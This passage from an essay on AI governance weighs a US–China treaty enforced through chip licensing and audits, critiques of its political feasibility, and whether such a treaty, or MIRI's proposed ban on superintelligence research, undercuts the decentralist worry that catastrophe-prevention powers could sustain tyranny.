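The treaty would be enforced by controlling chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, all the companies that make advanced chips are in the United States, China or countries heavily dependent on them. The two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors and inspectors. The governments would find existing chips by looking for giant data centres and tracing manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent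 of them. For every ten million chips, 150,000 would remain missing, more than enough for the 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example, though probably no single owner would hold them all.

Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification doesn't settle who keeps the lead. The plan gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which he thinks would make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. If he is right, a treaty is most likely to come from one country becoming strong enough to impose it, which would create the hegemon that both Kokotajlo and Buterin want to avoid.

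### Whether a hardware treaty concedes the first premise

The decentralists' first premise is that an apparatus able to prevent an AI catastrophe could also sustain a tyranny. A decentralist who accepts a hardware treaty has to explain how the treaty is consistent with that premise.

If the treaty would prevent the catastrophe and nobody could use it to sustain a tyranny, it is a counterexample to the premise. Decentralists could still oppose universal monitoring or a single developer, but they would need an argument against each.

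Buterin, by contrast, thinks the pause only buys time, so he can say that it isn't an apparatus able to prevent the catastrophe. This saves the premise, but long-term safety then depends entirely on distributed defence being ready when the pause ends. He also estimates that in five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does today. If so, dangerous work would move onto ordinary computers about halfway through a ten-year treaty, unless governments also slowed progress in chips and methods.

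MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, while leaving people free to use current AI. To enforce a ban on research, a government has to find out what scientists are working on, and perhaps what they tell each other. Such monitoring is much closer than counting chips to the apparatus that decentralists fear.

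A decentralist could also accept that a hardware treaty might sustain a tyranny but support it anyway, because the treaty's powers are narrow and the danger from AI is large. This position keeps the first premise but gives up the claim that control is always the greater danger. The decentralist would then disagree with Kokotajlo about how long the treaty should last, and about whether governments should let it lapse or extend it to research once chips no longer limit who can build dangerous AI.
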